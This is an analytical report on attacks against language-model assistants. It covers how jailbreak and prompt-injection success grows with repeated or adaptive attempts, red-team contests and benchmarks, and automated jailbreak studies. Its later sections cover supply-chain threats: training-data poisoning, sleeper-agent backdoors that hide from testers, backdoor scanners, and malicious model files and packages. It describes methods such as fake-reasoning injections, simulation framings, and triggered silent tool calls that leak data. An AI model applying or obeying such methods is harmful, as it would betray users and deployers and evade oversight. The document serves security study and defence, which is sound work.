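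Evidence from jailbreaks suggests that very hard targets are common and that most of them are not completely safe. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the Best-of-N data, looking at each of the 159 harmful requests separately. On any single request, success rose with repeated attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly because a minority had tiny chances of success, often too small to measure with the attempts available. The exception, Llama 3 8B, supports this explanation. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so no group of very hard requests held the average down, and the average rose faster than for the other models.

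Testers can use this pattern to estimate what a persistent attacker would achieve without making every attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each request, estimated how difficulty varied across the requests, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that an attack that does better on the first attempt can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations of the text did worse than a more sophisticated method on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A company that compares defences by their single-attempt rates could similarly misjudge which works better against repeated attacks.

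The average is also a poor guide for a particular company, which usually has only one assistant to protect. If its assistant is one of the easier targets, with a 7.5% chance of being breached on each attempt, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. If it is one of the hardest, all hundred may fail. The company can find out how vulnerable its assistant is only by testing it repeatedly.

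### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula also assumes that the attacker never improves. Real attackers can read a refusal, work out what caused it and try something else. The chance of success then changes from one attempt to the next, and the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ), where each *p* is the chance of success on that attempt. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance and gains one percentage point after every failure. Over ten attempts, this attacker would succeed about 43% of the time, compared with about 10% if the chance stayed at 1%.

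CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new injections specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. A defender who had relied on the older attacks to measure the risk would have greatly underestimated it.

It is less clear that an automated attacker learns much within a few attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues compared trying each request on a fixed list of 300 harmful requests once with giving their attacking model up to ten attempts at each. The more elaborate defence in the table wraps the user's message in a warning and has the model check its own answer before releasing it.

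| Model and defence | Fixed list, one attempt | Attacking model, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warning and answer check | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warning and answer check | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Across all the defences they tried, the extra attempts added between 8 and 40 percentage points to the attack success rate. To see where the increase came from, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the test on 100 requests with Qwen, hiding its replies and telling the attacking model only that each attempt had failed. The attacking model still succeeded on 70 requests against the undefended model, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the defended model it succeeded on 41 instead of 48, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from trying again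 with a new prompt. But the attacking model was small and saw only the last six attempts, so a stronger model or a skilled person might make better use of the same replies.

Repeated attempts also revealed a difference between defences that a single attempt had not shown. On Llama, a reminder to refuse harmful requests let through 8% of requests against the fixed list, and a method that marks the user's message as untrusted let through 7%. With ten attempts, those figures rose to 16% and 31%. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can persuade a model to stop treating part of its input as mere data, but has less to argue against when the model is given a plain statement of its duties.

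Even when an attacking program revises its attacks, the overall success rate can stay below what the simple formula predicts, because some targets remain harder than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a programming agent against a program that could refine its injections over 200 attempts. In the model's standard mode, the success rate rose from 0.7% with one attempt to 17.5% with 200. It would have reached about 75% if the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed against every target. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released earlier, the rate rose from 29.9% to 87.5%. Both models were much easier to beat with repeated attempts than their single-attempt rates suggest, but the attacker still failed on far more targets with the newer model.

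### What detection changes

So far the attacker could fail without consequences. The LLMail-Inject contest worked like this, since contestants paid no penalty for a failed email and learned after each one which steps had succeeded. They also knew which defences they faced. Even so, in the first round fewer than 1% of about 371,000 emails reached the assistant, avoided detection and got it to send the right message. Teams that eventually succeeded had typically failed many times first, and how many depended on the detector:

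| Detector | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|
| A classifier that reads the text of the email | 89 |
| A detector that looks for changes in a model's internal activity when it reads the email | 159 |
| A second language model that judges whether the email is an attack | 506 |

These averages leave out the teams that never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. But they were also raised by a few teams that needed very many attempts. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426 attempts, nearly five times the average. Many teams must therefore have succeeded well before their eighty-ninth email.

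A real bank might notice the failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure has a probability *d* of ending the campaign, for example because the bank blocks the sender. An attempt can then succeed, with probability *p*, or fail and end the campaign, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails without consequences and the attacker is back at the start. Those harmless failures don't affect who wins in the end, so the attacker's chance of succeeding before being stopped is

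*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, this comes to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. The chance is about 50% with *d* at 1%, and about 2% with *d* at 50%. Without detection, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. The result depends mainly on how *p* compares with *d*, so a bank can gain as much from noticing failures more often as from making its assistant harder to trick. If every email in the contest had been equally likely to succeed, a 10% risk of being stopped after each failure would have cut a team's chance of eventually succeeding to about 10% against the text classifier and 2% against the model acting as judge.

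The formula holds only if the campaign ends. An attacker who can open a new account after every ban can start a new campaign each time, and if each campaign has a 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 62%.

It also assumes that the attacker's failures happen where the bank can see them. This is often untrue, because anyone can rent the model that the bank uses. The thief can open an account with the model's provider, write a plausible system prompt for a bank assistant, connect it to a fake payment form and send it false invoices all week without the bank seeing any of the failures. Because outputs vary, the thief can also try each promising invoice a hundred times and keep only one that works nearly every time. The bank then receives a single email. If it has an 80% chance of working, the bank's 10% chance of noticing a failure hardly matters, because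 there will probably be no failure to notice.

Rehearsal works less well when the copy differs from the real assistant, and the thief can't see the bank's system prompt, tools or filters. But the copy may not need to be very accurate. The injections that CAISI developed in its simulated office also worked without changes in simulated travel, messaging and banking systems. The LLMail-Inject contestants didn't know the assistant's system prompt or the name of the tool they had to make it use. The bank can make rehearsal harder by keeping its filters private and changing them from time to time, since an invoice that works on the thief's copy may then fail at the bank.

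The model's provider is better placed than the bank to catch a rehearsal, because the failed attempts pass through its servers. But the provider would have to distinguish these attempts from messages sent by security testers and by programmers building a real bank assistant, which may be very similar. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights can avoid the provider as well, by rehearsing on a private computer.

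## How often do attacks on current models succeed?

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how often attacks on the model succeed. Published success rates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, sometimes for closely related models in the same document. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose the attacks and what they counted. Some testers report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can be many times higher.

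### A public competition

Gray Swan ran a three-week contest with government institutes and leading AI developers, in which 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded, or roughly 3%.

In each of the 41 scenarios, the contestant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant has to write a fake marketing email that gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an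 attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the models took harmful actions, because many attacks got the agent to act but failed the concealment test when its reply revealed the action. Only about 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that test, which implies that it took such an action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%.

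The models look much less secure when successes are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. In the main rounds, contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios. They beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13, about a third, even though it resisted 99.5% of attempts. Successes against each model also kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate. This may be because contestants could move to another scenario once they had beaten one, whereas a program that keeps attacking a fixed set of targets gets diminishing returns.

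More capable models weren't reliably safer. Those with higher scores on a test of graduate-level science tended to resist attacks slightly better, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

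After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, transferred best. These 44 attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants text that works on many systems would therefore benefit from practising on the most resistant one. These figures may be somewhat inflated because contestants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models.

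Some attacks also transferred between tasks. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Between them, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers sorted all the attempts by technique, the most successful was inserting fake reasoning for the model to continue. It worked 4.3% of the time, not far above the average. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so this technique may work differently on a model that reasons before it acts.

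Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which action to aim for. That is reasonable for a typical contestant's attempt, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average probably understates what an expert could do. The rules also limited contestants to one piece of text to persuade the agent, whereas a real attacker might send a series of emails.

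### Scores on a fixed benchmark

Gray Swan uses highly transferable attacks from its contests as a *benchmark*, a fixed test for comparing newer models. The edition from the first half of 2026 contains 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Every attack is meant to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as stealing or destroying data or making a payment the user didn't intend.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, which describes the developer's tests of the model, that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it got worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). If a customer pasted the builder's email into the bank's chat window instead of letting the assistant fetch it, the thief's line would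 be part of her own message.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier, gives benchmark figures for how likely an attacker was to find a successful attack within a given number of attempts against Opus 5 and against two more capable models.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
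| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Anthropic announced its successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

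Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models with their general misuse filters on but without protections specific to injection, while it tested other models through their public services, which may include such protections. Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals.

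Training on known attacks could also affect the scores. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models for research on robustness. A model trained on those attacks would probably resist later ones in the same style better, but its benchmark score wouldn't show whether it had become more robust in general.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of contest attempts, a figure that includes all the participants' failed ideas. When the organisers replayed only attacks that had beaten at least one model, the rate was 2.5%. In Gray Swan's November 2025 test, which used attacks that had worked on several models, it was 4.7%. The scenarios also differed, so the selection of attacks may not explain the whole rise. A company can't safely compare scores from different editions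 of a benchmark. For example, Anthropic's September figures cover 670 attacks and nine scenarios that its previous figures did not.

Some of these tests are also becoming too easy to be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer measure much improvement. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests missed.

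PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark, from attack methods it found in its own security research. The tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. As a security vendor, the company has good reason to advertise such a result, but if the claim is correct, a model can resist every attack in older benchmarks and still fail a new one.

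### Attackers that practise on the test

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade and trains it on the same scenarios that the company later uses to test models. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human experts. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it on newer ones without retraining, allowing 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios. The company has since made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the following results with its injection protections turned off.

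| Model | Earlier Shade: attempts that succeeded | Earlier Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts that succeeded | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
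| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 40.3% | 40 of 40 |

Every successful attack in the top row came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that may answer instead when Anthropic's misuse filters flag a request to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests from the earlier Shade and 2,826 from the stronger one, and followed no injections. That is encouraging, but the filters may have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached Fable 5.1.

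Opus 4.8 allows a fairly direct comparison between the two kinds of test, because it also stood in for Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark. Only one attack succeeded against it in 1,653 runs on that benchmark. The earlier Shade succeeded in 9.8% of its attempts on Opus 4.8, about 160 times as often.

Both results can be true because they measure resistance to different attackers. The benchmark replays text that people wrote to beat other models, so it is weak evidence of how Opus 4.8 handles text written to beat it. Shade had practised on related models in the same situations used to test Opus 4.8. It also had 200 attempts at each scenario, compared with at most 15 in the published benchmark figures, and more attempts raise the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds.

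Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in far more scenarios when the attacker improved, though the model had not changed. In the earlier Shade test, Sonnet 5 answered every request itself. With its reasoning on, about 24 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, across 7 of the 40 scenarios. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 36 of the 40. A company that had relied on the earlier result would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to attack, even though Gray Swan had used a system trained to attack models.

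The stronger attacker also changed the ranking. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier Shade but more vulnerable against the stronger one. Turning off Sonnet 5's reasoning seemed to make it slightly safer in one test but made it much more vulnerable in the other. Part of the difference between models comes from which requests the filters diverted, so the table doesn't show which model resists injection best. Gray Swan also found that it had recorded reasoning as off in some earlier test runs of Claude 5 models when it was on, so some figures in older system cards describe the wrong setting.

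Success rates also differ between kinds of work, but the order varies from test to test. On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it controlled a computer through its screen. An attacker had a 4.1% chance of success within fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3% in programming and 0% in other work with tools. Shade's results were the opposite. It broke 31 programming scenarios but only 2 of 14 screen-control scenarios, where it succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. In the public contest, attackers had succeeded most often in work with tools (4.8% of attempts) and least often in programming (2.5%).

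For web browsing, Anthropic took attacks that professional testers had prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on newer models, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The attacks succeeded at least once in 10 scenarios for Fable 5.1, 7 for Opus 5 and 2 for Sonnet 5, again without protections specific to injection. The browsing and programming tests used different attackers and numbers of attempts, so these figures don't establish that browsing is safer than programming. A company planning to use a browser agent should test that agent rather than rely on a figure from another setting.

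### The dispute over adaptive tests

Critics of fixed tests argue that a developer has to choose a defence before an attacker chooses how to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, is named for this order. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic also cites it, and warns that testing against a collection of known attacks can give a false sense of security because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one.

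Anthropic also argues that adaptive tests give attackers too many advantages. It says that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking, can't practise on it directly, and risk detection with each further attempt. It regards the stronger version of Shade as a stress test, with an attacker well beyond those it expects in practice, but plans to use it as its main programming test from now on.

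How much an attacker knows depends on the target. The thief can't see the bank's system prompt or payment form, so a test that lets the attacker practise on both probably overstates the danger to the bank. Secrecy protects a popular programming agent much less, because an attacker can install the same product its users have and practise on it for weeks.

Detection is also less of an obstacle when an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes, because each recipient would see only one suspicious email. The email service or the model's provider might notice the pattern, but the bank might not.

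Shade's task was in one way harder than a determined criminal's, because Gray Swan trained it on older Claude models and didn't retrain it for the new ones. A criminal can pay to practise on the current model. The objection that adaptive tests are unrealistic is therefore weaker for widely sold agents with standard settings than for private, unusual systems. For most companies, the true success rate probably lies somewhere between the results of the two kinds of test, which is a very wide range.

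Neither kind of test measures how often attacks arrive. Dziemian and colleagues argue that even a low success rate matters when agents process thousands of outside messages a day, but nearly all of those messages will be harmless. Suppose the bank's assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and one of them contains an injection. If 0.1% of injections succeed, the bank can expect one success about every three years. If 9.8% succeed, as with the earlier Shade on Opus 4.8, it can expect one about every ten days. Ten times as many malicious emails would make successes ten times as frequent in both cases.

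### Automated jailbreaks

All of these tests involve instructions planted by a third party. Jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, need separate tests because a model is supposed to do most of what its user asks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from fraud and malware to copyright infringement. An openly available model without the usual refusals directed the attacks, with no help from human experts. Five language models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four classified as harmful.

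The simplest attacks disguised the request in a fixed way, such as with a code or a role-play template. Another method rewrote each request once, before any reply, to make it more persuasive. In *repeated refinement*, the attacking model read each refusal and tried again. In *tree search*, it developed several versions at once, dropped the unpromising ones and continued with the rest.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
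|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated refinement | 7.7% | 4.7% (incomplete test) | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Franco counted a whole tree search on one request as a single attempt, even though it could involve many prompts, so these rates aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates for injection. As in the injection tests, attacks that responded to refusals did far better than fixed disguises, which almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of rewriting, and further rounds added little. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues found long, steady gains when they altered requests at random on older models. A capable attacking model may find the weak requests sooner.

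The two attacks tried on all three models had a combined success rate of 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest, compared with 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. The gap between the two Fable models was largest for the single persuasive rewording, which succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, with a newer attacking model, so part of the increase may come from a better attacker. Franco's conclusion that newer versions aren't always more robust is plausible, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop in robustness comes from the model itself.

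In the tree-search tests, attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, apparently mostly because Fable 5 answered fewer requests. It gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the requests that the models did answer, the attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Giving no reply prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, but an honest user with an unusual request might also get no answer.

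The judges often disagreed about what counts as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the answers the panel examined to be harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20% to be. Because Gemini confirmed so few, a jailbreak usually counted only if all four other judges agreed. A different panel could have produced noticeably higher or lower success rates, though Franco used the same panel for all three models.

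An overall rate also doesn't show which kinds of request a model fails on. Opus 4.8 was more likely than the Fable models to help with ransomware and programs that exploit software flaws. Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all of those requests but gave harmful answers to 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Franco's results don't contradict this, because Anthropic's additional filters for the model focus on biology and cybersecurity, and the worst failures in Franco's tests were in other areas.

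## How can a model be tampered with before it reaches its users?

An attacker who can tamper with a model before the bank deploys it can choose the wording first and train the model to respond to it, whereas the thief who emails the bank's assistant has to find wording that happens to work on a model somebody else trained. The bank is exposed to such tampering because it builds very little of what its assistant runs on. It rents or downloads a model, installs other people's software around it and connects tools that outside companies maintain. Security engineers call all of this the *supply chain*.

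| What the bank relies on | What an attacker could do | When the harm starts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publish documents that a developer will collect | When the trigger appears |
| Fine-tuning data | Infiltrate a contractor that supplies examples | When the trigger appears |
| Downloaded weights | Train a backdoor into a model and upload it | When the trigger appears |
| Model files | Add a program that runs when someone loads the model | On loading |
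| Software packages | Publish a malicious update | On installation or first use |
| Tools and skills | Change the instructions or code that an agent loads | When the agent uses them |

*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, and companies use it to fit a model to a particular job. A *skill* is a set of written instructions, often with small programs, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task.

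### How poisoning creates a backdoor

Suppose a criminal wants payment assistants to skip their checks whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase. The criminal writes examples of an assistant skipping the checks when the phrase appears, then gets them into a developer's training data. Nearly all the other data is clean. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit all of the data, which the model can do by behaving normally unless the phrase appears. Testers who don't know the phrase see a normal model. Months later, the criminal emails an invoice containing the phrase to a bank that has deployed the model, to get the assistant to skip its checks.

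Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, write this as a rule with two cases. Let *b*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model normally gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *t*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the attacker wants. If *T* is the trigger, a model with a backdoor follows

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *t*(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *b*(*y* | *x*) if it does not

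A well-made backdoor works almost every time it is triggered, so the attacker doesn't need the many attempts that a prompt injection with a 1% success rate requires. The backdoor also works at every company that deploys the model, whereas a false entry in an agent's memory affects only that agent. Changing the system prompt doesn't remove the backdoor. The attack can still fail before deployment if the poisoned examples don't get into the training data or if later training removes their effect.

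The attacker usually still has to get the trigger into the model's input, though some triggers appear there without the attacker's help. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, mentions earlier experiments in which the trigger was the year stated in the prompt, or news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described here. Larger models seemed safer because they train on more text.

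Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

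Souly and colleagues planted a harmless behaviour: a model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They measured it by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text.

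The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the extra clean text did not dilute their effect.

Shorter experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned training examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the model still refused harmful requests without the trigger. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through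 OpenAI's public service.

The fine-tuning result involves a more dangerous behaviour, but it requires an attacker with more access. Anyone can publish a web page, while fine-tuning data often comes from hired contractors. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied how feasible it is to infiltrate those contractors much less than they have studied manipulating web text. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Developers filter the data they collect, and pages of random tokens should be fairly easy to remove, but a poisoned page written in ordinary prose would be harder to spot.

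Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 web pages could make a leading model steal data. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and they didn't put the models trained from scratch through the safety training that a developer applies before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors do, but only in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during the initial training. A complicated behaviour might also need more examples than gibberish does. The result still undermines the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poisoned pages.

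*SilentCall* covers a behaviour more useful to a thief. When the trigger is present, a poisoned agent makes an extra tool call, but the user gets the same reply as without it. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. When they outnumbered the clean examples, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which could expose the backdoor. The trigger was an ordinary detail of the agent's context, so a filter can't remove it without knowing which detail to look for. *SilentCall* also cites work by Zhang and Pei (2026), whose poisoned agents sent out users' information through what looked like routine searches. Two widely available filtering products failed to stop them.

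### Looking for a backdoor

Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10²² possible five-token triggers, which would take about a billion years to test at a million per second. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic put backdoors in models and then trained the models to behave well. The backdoors remained, and training against attacks made them harder to detect.

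Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to narrow the search. Models memorise some of their training text, and models with backdoors tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings, then looks for strings that recur in the output.

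The scanner next puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. The first two are that the model's answers become much less varied and that they differ sharply from its usual ones. The third is in its *attention*, the part of its calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's tokens. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because a fragment often works; for one very small model, a single vertical bar was enough.

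*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models, trained to write insecure code, were a harder test because their triggered output varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six, but not all.

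The scanner is a real advance because it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large leading model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. If the attacker instead used a few hundred web pages among billions of training tokens, the model might memorise them less strongly, leaving less for the scanner to find. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the method looks for fixed triggers and would have more trouble with one that changes or depends on context.

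Other methods look for the trigger's meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a good lead but no proof. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

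A backdoor may be easier to detect while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to distinguish triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even though its builders had not used the trigger. Such a classifier could monitor a deployed model, but it can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears. The same analysis reports that one specialised training method, which deliberately disturbs the model's internal activity, removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did, without knowledge of the trigger.

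### Malicious files, packages and skills

An attacker who only wants passwords can tamper with a model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that someone can put ordinary malware in a model's files so that it runs when a user loads the model. A malware scanner can look for this, but not for a learned backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights.

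HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which someone posted a fake version of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The fake copied the real model's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run an accompanying program. On Windows, the program stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the download count. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the fake, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and the popularity figures that might have reassured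 a buyer were part of the fraud.

On March 24, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program switch between models from different companies. The group published them on PyPI, the standard site for Python packages. These versions stole passwords and access keys, and tried to spread to other machines. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* explains that the package made a good target because it sits between a company's programs and its model providers, so it often has the keys to all of them.

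The attackers reached LiteLLM through another supplier. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to March 19, when they compromised Trivy, a tool that programmers use to check software for weaknesses. LiteLLM's automated publishing process ran Trivy, which exposed the credentials for LiteLLM's PyPI account. Malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, appeared three days after those of LiteLLM.

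PyPI blocked the LiteLLM package after about three hours, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, though other accounts give shorter times. LiteLLM is usually downloaded around 425,000 times in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been older versions or repeated downloads by automated systems, so probably far fewer companies were affected. A bug in the malware also limited the damage. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports that the bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how people noticed it. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

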